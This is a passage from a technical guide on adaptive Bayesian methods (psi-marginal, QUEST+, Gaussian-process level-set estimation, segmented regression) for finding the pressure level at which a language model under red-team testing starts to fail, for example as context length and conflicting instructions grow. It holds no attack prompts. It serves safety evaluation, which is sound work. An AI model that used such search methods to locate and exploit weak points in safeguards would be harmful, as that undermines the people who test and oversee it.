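$$H[P(\theta)] = -\sum_i P(\theta_i)\log_2 P(\theta_i)$$

Entropy is zero when one value is certain and largest when all values are equally likely. The expected information gain of a trial at dose $d$ is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the trial. The average covers both possible results, weighted by how likely each one is:

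$$\text{EIG}(d) = H[P(\theta)] - \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(y \mid d)\,H[P(\theta \mid d, y)]$$

As before, $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run. The team calculates this score for every dose on the ladder, runs the trial at the highest-scoring dose, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeats with the updated probabilities as the new prior.

### One step on the constructed example

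Suppose the team knows that the slope is 0.847 and thinks the curve's midpoint is equally likely to be at level 5, 6 or 7. Its uncertainty about the midpoint is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits.

A trial at level 6 fails with probability 0.70, 0.50 or 0.30, depending on the midpoint. After a failure, the probabilities of the three midpoints become 47%, 33% and 20%. After a safe run, they become 20%, 33% and 47%. The entropy is 1.51 bits in both cases, so the expected information gain is about 0.079 bits.

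| Level | Failure probability if midpoint is 5 | If midpoint is 6 | If midpoint is 7 | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.068 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.079 |
| 7 | 0.845 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.068 |
| 8 | 0.927 | 0.845 | 0.70 | 0.044 |

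Level 6 has the highest score. Level 2 scores about a seventh as much, because a trial there would almost certainly be safe wherever the midpoint is. A rule that targets a 30% failure probability would select level 5, where the average is 32%.

Even the best trial removes only a twentieth of the uncertainty. At that rate the team would need 20 trials to remove all of it, and the rate falls as the team learns more. After one failure at level 6, that level still has the highest score, but its expected gain has dropped to 0.071 bits. By exact calculation, a team that ran 20 trials at level 6 and then named the most probable midpoint would be right 76% of the time, or 83% with 30 trials.

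Distinguishing neighbouring levels takes most of the trials. If all eight levels were equally likely midpoints, the first trial, at level 5, would yield 0.37 bits, because one result can make distant levels much less likely. A steeper slope would also make trials more informative. With the slope of 3 per level used earlier for single prompts, the best trial for distinguishing three candidate midpoints would yield 0.48 bits, six times as much as with the gentler slope.

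The update works however the team chose its earlier doses, so a team can switch to this method partway through a search. The ten trials of the up-and-down run described earlier would change the probabilities of midpoints 5, 6 and 7 from one-third each to 21%, 46% and 33%. The entropy would fall by only 0.07 bits, partly because the early failure at level 4 is evidence for a lower midpoint, while the three safe runs at level 5 are evidence for a higher one.

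Entropy also doesn't depend on the distance between levels, so confusing level 5 with level 6 counts the same as confusing level 5 with level 8. Bak and Pillow mention another utility function, based on the variance of the estimates, which penalises large errors more. A team that cares how many levels off its estimate is may prefer to minimise the expected variance of the threshold.

### The four-parameter psychometric function

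The logistic curve in the constructed example falls to zero at low doses and rises to one at high doses. Real failure curves may do neither. Researchers who study the senses use a more general curve, the psychometric function:

$$p(d) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(d)$$

$F$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, such as the logistic, with midpoint $\mu$ and slope $\beta$. The guess rate $\gamma$ is the bottom of the failure curve, and the lapse rate $\lambda$ is the gap between its top and 100%.

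In a hearing test, the guess rate is the share of "yes" answers when there is no sound, and the lapse rate is the share of loud sounds the listener misses, perhaps through inattention. For a model under test, the guess rate is the failure rate without pressure. The lapse rate is the share of runs that stay safe however strong the pressure, for example because the model misreads the task or a filter sometimes blocks the response. The location parameter (the "threshold" in this literature) sets how much pressure the model withstands, and the slope sets how abruptly its behaviour changes as pressure increases.

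Judge errors also show up as guess and lapse rates. If the model's own curve runs from 0 to 1, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 produces an observed curve with a guess rate and a lapse rate of 0.1 each. The team still needs labelled examples to separate the judge's errors from the model's behaviour, because a fitted curve cannot do this.

With a logistic $F$, the failure threshold at target rate $p^*$ is

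$$d^* = \mu + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p^*-\gamma}{1-\lambda-p^*}$$

If the lapse rate in the constructed example were 20% instead of zero, the 30% threshold would move from level 5 to level 5.4. With a guess rate of 5% and no lapses, it would move to level 4.8.

### Psi, QUEST+ and psi-marginal

Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler published the psi method in 1999. It applies the loop above to two unknowns, the threshold and the slope, using a grid that assigns a probability to each possible pair. *A reliable and efficient adaptive Bayesian method to assess static lower limb position sense* describes how the method calculates the grid's probabilities after each possible response to each possible stimulus, then chooses the stimulus with the lowest expected entropy. With 30 thresholds, ten slopes, eight stimuli and two possible responses, a computer must update a 300-cell grid 16 times before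 each trial, which takes a fraction of a second.

Watson's *QUEST+* (2017) extends the approach to a wide range of experiments, including ones with several stimulus properties or with ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. A red team whose judge gives graded scores could use it by modelling the probability of each grade at each dose. Unlike an average score, this model keeps partial and full compliance separate. *QuestPlus* (2018), a standalone MATLAB implementation, can also indicate when to stop testing.

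The guess and lapse rates are usually nuisance parameters, which the team needs only to interpret the results. If the grid includes them, a method that gives all four parameters equal weight may use trials at the very top of the ladder to measure the lapse rate. Fixing the lapse rate at an assumed value avoids this, but Prins, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, warns that a wrong value can bias both the threshold and the slope. The bias can persist or grow if the researcher frees the lapse rate only in the final fit.

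Prins's psi-marginal method keeps every parameter in the grid but scores only the uncertainty in the parameters of interest. It sums the probabilities over all values of the nuisance parameters (marginalising) and calculates the entropy of the resulting distribution. The method can still run a trial at an extreme dose, but only if that is the best way to learn about the threshold. When Prins made the slope a nuisance parameter as well, the method chose different doses, and the threshold estimate became more precise while the slope estimate became less precise. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* describes software that lets the user label each of the four parameters as of interest, nuisance or fixed.

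In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) found that psi-marginal and a close variant outperformed the other methods in simulations. With 120 trials, their threshold estimates were 3.6 times as precise as those from fixed, evenly tested intensities and 1.6 times as precise as those from psi. With 60 trials, they did about as well as psi did with 120. The simulations included no budget below 60 trials. The fixed design spread its trials over a wide range of intensities, so the gain would be smaller on an eight-level ladder that already brackets the threshold.

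### What classical optimal design recommends

Classical optimal design finds the best doses for a fixed number of trials on a known curve. The curve is unknown during a search, but these doses show where a good adaptive method should eventually place its queries.

If the slope is known and only the midpoint matters, every trial belongs at the dose that fails half the time, because information per trial peaks there. If both matter, the usual choice is the D-optimal design, which minimises the area of the joint confidence region for the two parameters. For the logistic curve it puts half the trials at each of two doses, equally far below and above the midpoint. Let $z$ be the log-odds of failure at the upper dose and $p$ its failure probability. The confidence region is smallest when $z\,p(1-p)$ is largest. Trials far from the midpoint say more about the slope, which favours a large $z$, but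 their results are more predictable, which shrinks $p(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$z\tanh(z/2) = 1, \qquad z = 1.543$$

The two failure probabilities are therefore 0.176 and 0.824. In the constructed example, these occur at doses 4.2 and 7.8, so the nearest design on the ladder is 15 trials at level 4 and 15 at level 8.

| Design with 30 trials | Standard error of the slope | Standard error of the 30% threshold |
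|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 15 each at levels 4 and 8 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| All at level 5 | cannot be estimated | 0.47 |

These large-sample figures are optimistic, but their ranking of the designs is informative. Compared with the even spread, the near-D-optimal design estimates the slope more precisely and the 30% threshold slightly less precisely. Half of its trials are at level 8, three levels above the threshold. The best design for estimating only the threshold puts every trial at the threshold, even when the slope is unknown, because this requires no extrapolation.

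Since the team doesn't know where the threshold is, an adaptive method has to spread its early trials and then narrow down, and what it narrows down to depends on the quantity it scores. As results accumulate, minimising the entropy of midpoint and slope together becomes nearly the same as D-optimal design, so psi tends to split its trials between the two sides of the curve. A red team should therefore write the curve in terms of the threshold it wants. For the logistic curve,

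$$\ln\frac{p(d)}{1-p(d)} = \ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} + \beta\,(d-d^*)$$

Psi-marginal will concentrate its later trials near the 30% dose if $d^*$ is the parameter of interest and the slope, guess rate and lapse rate are nuisance parameters.

### Networks trained to choose queries

Scoring every dose on a grid is fast with two parameters but slows down as parameters are added. Amortised methods do the heavy computation in advance by training a neural network on a very large number of simulated experiments. The network then proposes each query almost instantly.

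In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one network both to choose queries and to estimate the parameters. They compared it with QUEST+ and psi-marginal on a psychometric task with four unknown parameters and 30 queries. All three methods estimated the threshold and slope about equally well. When the aim was to estimate the guess and lapse rates, ALINE and psi-marginal did much better than QUEST+, which targeted all four parameters and used its queries mainly on the two that are easier to learn. ALINE's queries clustered near the estimated threshold when the aim was to estimate the threshold and slope, and at the extremes when it was to estimate the guess and lapse rates.

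ALINE took 0.002 seconds to choose a query, compared with 0.02 for psi-marginal and 0.07 for QUEST+. The difference matters in an experiment that shows someone a new image every second, but it doesn't help a red team whose trials take minutes. ALINE also takes about 20 hours to train for every 100,000 rounds and needs retraining whenever the prior changes.

A later network, IMBUE, removes that last restriction by accepting a prior or the results of earlier experiments without retraining. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* and tested it in 500 simulated runs of a similar task, again with 30 yes-or-no trials. Without earlier results, IMBUE was about as accurate as ALINE, QUEST+ and psi-marginal. With results from five similar earlier participants, its error was lower than theirs from the second trial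 onwards, though the gap narrowed towards the end. With results from five unrelated participants, its error was close to theirs. ALINE did not benefit from relevant results when Zhao and colleagues simply appended them, and irrelevant results made it less accurate.

For a red team, the earlier participants would be previous versions of the model or related models, which makes this the more interesting of the two networks. But in these simulations, the earlier participants' thresholds differed from the current one by a standard deviation of only a tenth of the possible range, which is less than one level on an eight-level ladder. New safeguards could easily move a model's threshold further. A team can also put earlier results into the prior of an ordinary grid method, which needs no training and is easier to check. With one dose variable and 30 trials, psi-marginal is the more sensible choice.

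### Overconfident priors

An informative prior saves trials if it is right and wastes them if it is wrong. Suppose earlier tests lead the team to put 98% probability on a midpoint at level 8 and 2% on level 6, but the true midpoint is level 6. At level 7, the failure probability is 30% under the team's favoured midpoint and 70% under the true one. Each failure multiplies the odds of level 6 by 2.33, and each safe run divides them by the same amount. The team needs five more failures than safe runs before level 6 becomes the more probable midpoint, which takes 12.5 trials on average. Starting with 10% on level 6 would reduce that average to 7.5.

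Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they used 20 measurements to locate two hidden signal sources. After five measurements, the information score was 5.8 with a good prior, 4.3 with a flat one and 3.9 with a confident but wrong one. After all 20, the scores were 13.0, 12.8 and 12.6. A prior therefore matters most early, and a red team with few queries may not get past that stage.

The simplest remedy is to mix the informative prior with a flat one, for example by spreading a fifth of the probability evenly over the whole ladder and somewhat beyond it. No plausible threshold should have a prior probability of zero, because Bayes' rule can never raise it above zero. At the end, the team can repeat the analysis with a flat prior. If the estimate moves by a level or more, the result depends heavily on the prior, and the team should report both estimates.

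As a safeguard, IMBUE automatically filters out earlier results that do not fit the current ones. The filter needs data to work, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is less reliable in the first few trials, when an informative prior has the most influence. On a task about consumer preferences, the filter's average reliability score after two of ten trials was 0.82 for relevant earlier results and 0.48 for irrelevant ones, with a cutoff of 0.5. By the tenth trial, the scores were 0.91 and 0.25.

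### Wrong curve shapes

All these scores assume that the true curve belongs to the family in the grid. If it doesn't, the method can assign high probability to a wrong answer, and the doses it selects may not reveal the error.

Lapses are a common cause. Suppose the slope is 3 per level and the team sees one safe run at level 8. If the team assumes that lapses never happen, this result is about 200 times as likely with a midpoint at level 8 as with one at level 6. With an assumed lapse rate of 10%, it is only 5.4 times as likely. If the team ignores lapses, a single blocked response could therefore outweigh the evidence from many earlier trials. Including lapses in the grid prevents this. Tanner, Hill and colleagues (2005) also found that including nuisance parameters in a method based on psi made its estimates less biased.

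Deciding how to handle the slope is harder. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, a study of depth perception, explains that researchers often fix the slope because estimating it for each person takes many more trials, although a wrong value can bias the threshold estimate. Marginalising over a moderate range of slopes is a reasonable compromise for 30 trials.

The worst errors occur when the curve rises and then falls. Chopin and colleagues simulated people whose depth perception improves as the difference between the two eyes' images grows but fails when it becomes too large. Every method that assumed a steadily rising curve had a median bias above 4,000%, and increasing the number of trials from 60 to 120 made little difference. Allowing for a fall brought the median bias below 5%.

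Allowing for a fall did not worsen psi-marginal's estimates at 120 trials, even when the true curve never fell, and worsened them slightly at 60. Chopin and colleagues also simulated participants who answered at random, and psi-marginal wrongly assigned about 4% of them a measurable threshold, up from almost none. Psi did so for more than a fifth. The equivalent in red teaming is a model that fails equally often at every dose, so any threshold reported for it is an artefact. The effect of allowing for a fall at 30 trials is unknown and probably worse, so a team with good outside evidence that failure rises with dose can keep the simpler curve. Otherwise it should include falling curves in the grid. A Gaussian process, which assumes no fixed formula, is more flexible still but generally needs more data.

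### One step at a time, and several at once

Psi, QUEST+ and psi-marginal are greedy, meaning they choose each trial as if it were the last. Huang and colleagues note that this may work poorly over a whole experiment because it ignores how one result affects the value of later ones. For example, an early trial at the top of the ladder may reveal almost nothing about the threshold, so psi-marginal gives it a low score, even though it would help the team judge whether a later safe run at a moderate dose reflects a high threshold or a lapse.

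In practice, greedy selection seems to lose little accuracy when there is only one dose variable. ALINE is trained to gain information over the whole sequence of 30 queries, yet its threshold and slope estimates were no better than those of the two greedy methods. Planning ahead may help more in harder problems. A red team can guard against most of the risk of greedy selection by running a few fixed trials, such as two at each end of the ladder, before adaptive selection begins. These trials also roughly check whether failure rises with dose.

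A related difficulty arises when a team runs a batch of trials in parallel, or collects a day's transcripts before a person scores them. If the team picks the highest-scoring dose for every trial, the whole batch will be at the same level. This can be harmless. In the worked step with three candidate midpoints, level 6 is the best choice for the second trial whatever the result of the first, so two trials there yield 0.150 bits whether the team runs them together or in sequence. Repeating a level is more wasteful at the start of a search. With eight equally likely midpoints, the average midpoint falls from 4.5 to 3.2 after a failure at level 5 and rises to 6.2 after a safe run, so the best second dose depends on the first result.

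The remedy is to score the batch as a whole. Five yes-or-no trials have at most 32 combinations of results, so a computer can calculate the expected entropy for each set of five doses and choose the best set. The doses in early batches will then cover several levels, and those in later batches will be closer together. Tanner and colleagues report that testing in blocks did not harm their method given enough trials, though 30 may be too few. They also recommend blocks to control for short-term shifts in performance. A red team that runs each batch's doses in random order is less likely to mistake a change in the provider's safeguards for an effect of dose.

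## Mapping a failure boundary over several input variables

The designs so far raise one dose and hold everything else fixed. But failure sometimes depends on two doses together. For example, a model may withstand either a long context or a conflicting instruction, but fail when given both. The failure threshold is then a curve on a plot of the two doses, or a surface if there are three. The failure rate is above the target on one side of this boundary and below it on the other.

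Suppose the ladder in the constructed example measures context length, $d$, and the team adds a second ladder of eight levels for the strength of a conflicting instruction, $c$. At the weakest conflict, the failure curve is the same as before. Each further level of conflict adds as much pressure as half a level of context:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.847\,\bigl[d + 0.5(c-1) - 6\bigr]$$

The 30% boundary is a straight line from context level 5 at the weakest conflict to 1.5 at the strongest. Of the 64 combinations, 44 are on or above it.

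A red team with 30 trials can't test even half of these 64 combinations once. Adding a third variable with eight levels makes 512 combinations, and testing each one four times would take 2,048 trials. The shortcuts for one variable don't help either. With one variable, a safe level and an unsafe level bracket the threshold, and a search can narrow the bracket to find it. With several variables, a bracket contains infinitely many points at the threshold, so there is no single point to find, as Bryan, Schneider and colleagues explain in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (2005).

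### Gaussian processes

The team can save trials if each result also says something about untested combinations nearby. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that does this without assuming a formula for the surface. It treats the unknown values at any set of points as jointly normal, with a correlation that depends on the distance between them. A common choice for two points at distance $r$ is

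$$\text{correlation} = e^{-r^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

where the length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the surface can change. With a length-scale of two levels, neighbouring levels have a correlation of 0.88, and levels four apart have a correlation of 0.14. After some trials, Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean at every point, which is the current estimate, and a posterior standard deviation, which is small near tested points and large far from them.

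Failure probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the model needs an extra step for yes-or-no results. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, put the Gaussian process on a hidden score $f$ that can take any value, and convert it to a probability with $p = \Phi(f)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 30% target corresponds to a score of $\gamma = -0.524$. If the posterior mean and standard deviation at a point $x$ are $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$, the probability that its failure rate is above the target is

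$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\gamma}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

With yes-or-no results the exact posterior is no longer normal, so software approximates it with a normal one.

Suppose that before any trial every combination has a mean score of −0.524 and a standard deviation of 1. Each combination's failure rate is then equally likely to be above or below the target, and rates from 6% to 68% are within one standard deviation of the mean. Letham and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of a single trial on the tested combination and its neighbours.

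| Distance from the tested combination | Probability of being above target after a failure | After a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 82% | 32% |
| 1 level | 78% | 35% |
| 2 levels | 68% | 40% |
| 4 levels | 54% | 48% |

One trial therefore gives information about nearby combinations of inputs, and the length-scale sets how far that information extends. If the team sets the length-scale too long, the model's uncertainty will be too low at untested points. Thirty yes-or-no results are too few to estimate the length-scale well, and earlier tests on a similar ladder are a better guide. Context and conflict also need separate length-scales, because a one-level increase in context does not add the same pressure as a one-level increase in conflict.

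A plain Gaussian process does not assume that failure rises with dose. If the team has evidence that failure does rise, they can use a prior mean that increases along both ladders and let the process model departures from it.

### Level-set estimation

Level-set estimation is the task of sorting points into those above a chosen value and those below it. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, give a procedure for it, which they tested on problems such as mapping algae in a lake. In red-team terms, each round has four steps:

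1. For every combination, calculate a confidence band, $\mu(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$, and keep only the part that also falls within all its earlier bands.
2. Classify the combination as above the target if its whole band is above, or as below if its whole band is below, allowing a small tolerance. Otherwise leave it unclassified.
3. Among the unclassified combinations, find the most ambiguous one, whose band extends furthest past the target on its shorter side.
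4. Run a trial there and update the Gaussian process.

The search ends when no combination is left unclassified. If the bands from earlier rounds are ignored, the ambiguity in step 3 simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x)-\gamma|$$

With $\sqrt{\beta}$ set to 1.96, this is the straddle rule, which Bryan and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. It gives higher scores to points that are near the boundary and poorly known. A combination estimated to be on the boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.3, scores 0.59. One estimated to be 0.5 away, with a standard deviation of 0.8, scores 1.07, so the next trial tests the second combination.

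The uncertainty term is essential. When Bryan and colleagues chose points only by how hard they were to classify, the search found one stretch of the boundary and stayed there. On a winding boundary in two dimensions, that rule had not reached 99% accuracy after 10,000 measurements. Reaching it took an average of 106 measurements with straddle, 207 with a rule that reduced uncertainty everywhere, and 617 with random sampling. In four dimensions, reaching 95% accuracy took 1,265 measurements with straddle and 6,254 with random sampling. Each measurement in these tests returned the function's value, which is far more informative than a yes or no.

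Gotovos and colleagues also prove that their procedure classifies every point correctly, within the tolerance, with a chosen probability. The proof assumes normally distributed noise and requires wide bands. For 64 combinations and 95% confidence, $\sqrt{\beta}$ is 3.9 at the first trial and 5.4 at the thirtieth. The combination of the longest context and the weakest conflict fails 84.5% of the time. Classifying it as above the target would take roughly 25 to 30 trials if its neighbours contributed nothing and the tolerance were negligible. Using 1.96 instead would reduce this to a handful of trials, but would leave no guarantee for the map as a whole.

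### Looking ahead to the effect of a trial

Straddle scores a point by its current uncertainty. A look-ahead rule calculates how the map would change after a failure and after a safe run, and weights each change by the probability of that outcome. This resembles calculating the expected information gain about which side of the boundary each point is on. Letham and colleagues derived the first exact formula for this kind of calculation with yes-or-no results. With it, a computer can usually choose the next trial in under a second.

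Some look-ahead rules score a trial by its expected effect at the tested point alone, while others add up its expected effect over the whole map. Before any trial in the two-dose example, all 64 combinations have the same straddle score and the same local look-ahead score. But a trial near the centre reduces the expected number of misclassified combinations, which starts at 32, by 4.9 on average, while a trial in a corner reduces it by 2.0 because a corner has fewer neighbours.

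Uncertainty is also highest at the edges of the input space, where tested points lie on only one side, so straddle and local rules tend to place too many trials there. In a six-dimensional test by Letham and colleagues, one local rule placed 99% of its trials near an edge, compared with 47% for a quasi-random sequence, which spreads trials evenly without using any results.

With two input variables, all the level-set rules clearly beat the quasi-random sequence, and straddle was among the best, but with eight variables, straddle and the local rules did much worse than the sequence. Global rules based on entropy, or on the expected change in the size of the region below the threshold, did well in both cases. Letham and colleagues attribute the failures to noise. At their target of 75%, a single result has a standard deviation of 0.43, nearly as large as the full range of the surface, which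 ran from 0.5 to 1. At a 30% target, the standard deviation is 0.46, but a failure surface can run from 0 to 1, which makes the problem somewhat easier.

A red team with two input variables can therefore use the straddle rule, provided it watches for trials clustering at the edges of the input range. With more variables, it needs a global rule. In either case, it should first compare its plan with an even spread of trials in simulation, since even spreads proved hard to outperform.

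### When to stop mapping

Waiting until every combination is classified can take forever, because some combinations may lie almost exactly on the boundary. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, found that this rule often failed to stop within the budget. They instead allow a third answer, "too close to call", for points within a margin of total width $\varepsilon$ around the target. For each point, they take the smallest of three probabilities: that it is above the target, that it is below, and that it is outside the margin. Call this $r(x)$. The search stops when

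$$1 - \sum_x r(x) \ge \delta$$

At that moment, if the Gaussian process is a good model, the whole three-way classification is correct with probability at least $\delta$, a confidence level that Ishibashi and colleagues set to 0.99. The method also uses $r(x)$ to choose the next trial, picking the point where it is largest, so the search leaves a borderline point once that point is clearly within the margin.

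The criterion worked well on 20-by-20 grids and on maps of impurities in silicon, though it tended to stop late. All of these tests used real-valued measurements. For 64 combinations, a confidence of 0.99 requires an average $r(x)$ below 0.00016, so a typical combination would have to be about 3.6 standard deviations from the target or safely inside the margin. The paper's formula for setting the margin shows that 30 yes-or-no trials fall far short of this. If we keep the paper's settings and assume a prior standard deviation of 25 percentage points for each failure rate and the noise of a yes-or-no result at the 30% target, the margin extends 60 points to either side of the target, so almost every possible failure rate would count as too close to the target to classify.

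A red team with a small budget should base the margin on what it needs to know, for example 10 points either way, and expect to run out of trials first. The third category still helps present the result as a map of regions that are above the target, below it or unresolved.

### Priors borrowed from other models

The failure surfaces of earlier models can supply information that is missing from 30 trials. The most developed version of this idea for AI systems is *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, which learns a Gaussian process prior from the scores of other models. If earlier models tended to fail two questions together, a new model's failure on one raises its expected failure rate on the other.

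*ProEval* uses this prior to estimate an average failure rate, selecting the questions whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about the average. It also uses the prior to find failures. For this, it searches for the region where the score exceeds a limit (a superlevel set) and picks the most uncertain input among those likely to be in that region. Earlier Bayesian red teaming, such as *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023), also aimed to find failures.

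*ProEval* needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate an average to within one percentage point. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, one or two questions were often enough when other models had already answered the same benchmark. When *ProEval* searched a pool of reasoning problems for failures, 48% of the questions it picked produced one, compared with 17% of randomly picked questions. When it wrote new questions, 18.9% of them produced failures in GPT-5, compared with 5.1% for unguided generation.

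Neither result shows that the method can locate a boundary. An average can be accurate even when the individual estimates behind it are poor, because their errors cancel, and Huang and colleagues give this as one reason for the method's efficiency. In the one-dose constructed example, the failure rate averages 33% over the eight levels, but a model that failed 33% of the time at every level would have the same average and no threshold. Failure discovery also rewards trials far from the edge of the failure region, and *ProEval* reports no measure of how accurately it places that edge. The method treats yes-or-no scores as if they had normally distributed noise, which keeps the calculations exact and is reasonable for an average, but the position of a 30% boundary depends directly on the individual probabilities.

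Borrowed priors can also make estimates worse, a problem called negative transfer. When Huang and colleagues built the prior from badly matched models, the error in the average grew by up to 100 times. To prevent this, they group models by their pattern of failures on other benchmarks and borrow only from the target's own group. If that group has fewer than three models, *ProEval* gives no estimate. The prior also helps much less when no model has answered the benchmark before. In that setting, a version that relied on similarity between questions beat random sampling on only six of nine datasets.

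An outdated boundary map borrowed from an earlier model does more damage when the prior around it is narrow. Suppose the previous version of a model puts a combination's failure rate at 6%, one unit below the 30% target on the hidden score, and the new version fails there twice in two trials. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that this combination is above the target rises from 16% to 81%. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it starts at 0.04% and is still under 1% after both failures. The method would then have no reason to run more trials there, and the team could leave a new failure region off the map. A borrowed prior should therefore be wide, as on a single ladder.

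### Jumps that a smooth model blurs

A smooth Gaussian process fits some boundaries badly because the failure rate jumps from 5% to 95% between neighbouring levels. With a length-scale of two levels and a standard deviation of 1, neighbouring hidden scores typically differ by about 0.5 under the model. The jump is 3.3 units on that scale, nearly seven times as large. The fitted surface will either spread the rise over several levels or have a much shorter length-scale, which means each trial gives little information about neighbouring levels anywhere on the map.

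Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) studied this problem in engineering and biology in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*. They point out that a jump can leave no level set to find, because a quantity that goes straight from 0.05 to 0.95 never equals 0.30. They instead label each run by the side of the threshold it falls on and fit only the dividing surface. For this they use a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. They then spread new runs along the estimated boundary instead of clustering them at its most uncertain point.

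They compared methods by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and equals 1 for a perfect map. In a simulation of a ball rolling between two wells, with three inputs and 250 runs, a Gaussian process guided by straddle started well but never reached 0.97. In a model of a genetic switch with four inputs and the same budget, regression never reached 0.95, while their method sometimes reached 0.99.

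These simulators always return the same output for the same input, and Betti and colleagues leave noisy outputs to future work. A language model sampled at random can return different outputs for the same input. If its failure rate rises gradually, a classifier trained on single runs estimates the boundary where that rate crosses 50%, which in the constructed example is a full level above the 30% boundary. If the failure rate jumps from 5% to 95%, the two boundaries coincide, but about one label in 20 will still be wrong, and a single wrong label can bend the estimated boundary when there are only 30 labels.

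The method may also never discover a separate failure region, because it refines the part of the boundary that the initial trials found. Random sampling did best in the early stages on the most sharply curved test boundary. A team that suspects a sudden jump should therefore spread its first trials widely. If one variable seems responsible for the jump, the team can hold the others fixed and use the one-dimensional methods for sudden changes instead.

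### Cost grows with every variable

A failure boundary is a curve in two variables and a surface in three, so each added variable means more boundary to find. Trial counts in these studies rise with the number of variables, from about a hundred measurements for a smooth two-dimensional boundary to more than a thousand for a four-dimensional one. Finding cliffs in three or four dimensions took 200 to 250 runs. Almost all of these measurements were more informative than a single red-team trial.

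With 30 trials, a team can map the boundary only if it assumes a simple shape. If the failure boundary over context and conflict is a straight line, two points determine it, so the team can run one search along the context ladder at conflict level 1 and another at level 7, with 15 trials each. At best, when the slope of the dose-response curve is known and every trial is at the right dose, the standard error is 0.66 levels at each end. Midway between them it is 0.47, the same as for 30 trials on a single ladder. A real search would be less precise because it has to find both thresholds from scratch.

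The straight line is a strong assumption. If the two pressures reinforce each other, the boundary bends, and two searches can't detect the bend. A third search at conflict level 4 would test for one, but with ten trials per search, the standard error at every point is at least 0.81 levels, so the test would detect only a large bend. With three variables, locating the boundary takes at least three such searches, even if it is flat. A team with this budget will often learn more by fixing the second variable at the level it expects in use and locating one threshold precisely.

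## Segmented regression and sharp changes of behaviour

The methods so far locate the dose at which the failure rate reaches a target. A team may also want to know whether the model's behaviour changes abruptly, and at what dose. Suppose the software around a model discards the oldest messages once a conversation exceeds a fixed length. If the safety instruction is among them, the failure rate may jump at that length, and the developer can fix the cause or keep conversations below the limit. A gradual rise is harder to remedy. In the constructed example, moving down from level 5 to level 4 only reduces the failure rate from 30% to 15.5%.

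Segmented regression builds a sharp change of behaviour into the curve. The models join two or more straight lines at unknown values called breakpoints, and researchers in toxicology, epidemiology and ecology use them to estimate thresholds (Muggeo, 2008). In a red-team test that varies one dose, the breakpoint is the regime boundary.

### Jumps and bends on the log-odds scale

Write $\ell(d) = \ln\frac{p(d)}{1-p(d)}$ for the log-odds of failure at dose $d$. On this scale the logistic curve is a straight line. The jump model replaces it with two flat stretches:

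$$\ell(d) = \alpha + \delta\,\mathbf{1}(d > \tau)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(d>\tau)$ is 1 above the breakpoint $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so the log-odds are $\alpha$ up to the breakpoint and $\alpha+\delta$ beyond it. The bent-line model, or hinge, keeps the curve connected but changes its slope:

$$\ell(d) = \alpha + \beta d + \kappa\,(d-\tau)_+$$

Here $(d-\tau)_+$ is the distance above the breakpoint, or zero below it. The slope is $\beta$ before the breakpoint and $\beta+\kappa$ after it.

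The breakpoint of a hinge is usually at a different dose level from the failure threshold. Suppose the log-odds of failure stay at −3 up to level 4 and then rise by 1.5 per level. The failure rate is only 4.7% at the breakpoint, level 4, and reaches 30% at about level 5.4. If the failure rate instead jumps from 5% to 95%, the breakpoint is the threshold for any target rate in between.

### Fitting the breakpoint

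If the team knew the breakpoint $\tau$, either model would be an ordinary logistic regression, so the simplest way to estimate $\tau$ is to try every candidate value. For each candidate, the team fits the other parameters and records the best log-likelihood. These values form the profile likelihood, and the estimate is the candidate with the highest value. On an eight-level ladder, a jump has only seven possible places, because any $\tau$ between the same two neighbouring levels gives the same fit. For a hinge, the team can try values of $\tau$ in steps of a tenth of a level.

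Muggeo (2003), in *Estimating regression models with unknown break-points*, introduced a faster method for hinges, which works with any regression that has a linear predictor. Starting from a guess $\tau_0$, it approximates the bend by two terms that are linear in their coefficients:

$$\kappa(d-\tau)_+ \approx \kappa(d-\tau_0)_+ - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}(d>\tau_0), \qquad \gamma = \kappa(\tau-\tau_0)$$

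The team fits an ordinary regression with both terms, moves the guess to $\tau_0 + \gamma/\kappa$, and repeats until $\gamma$ is close to zero. In effect, each round fits separate lines to the doses below and above the guess, then moves the guess to where the lines cross.

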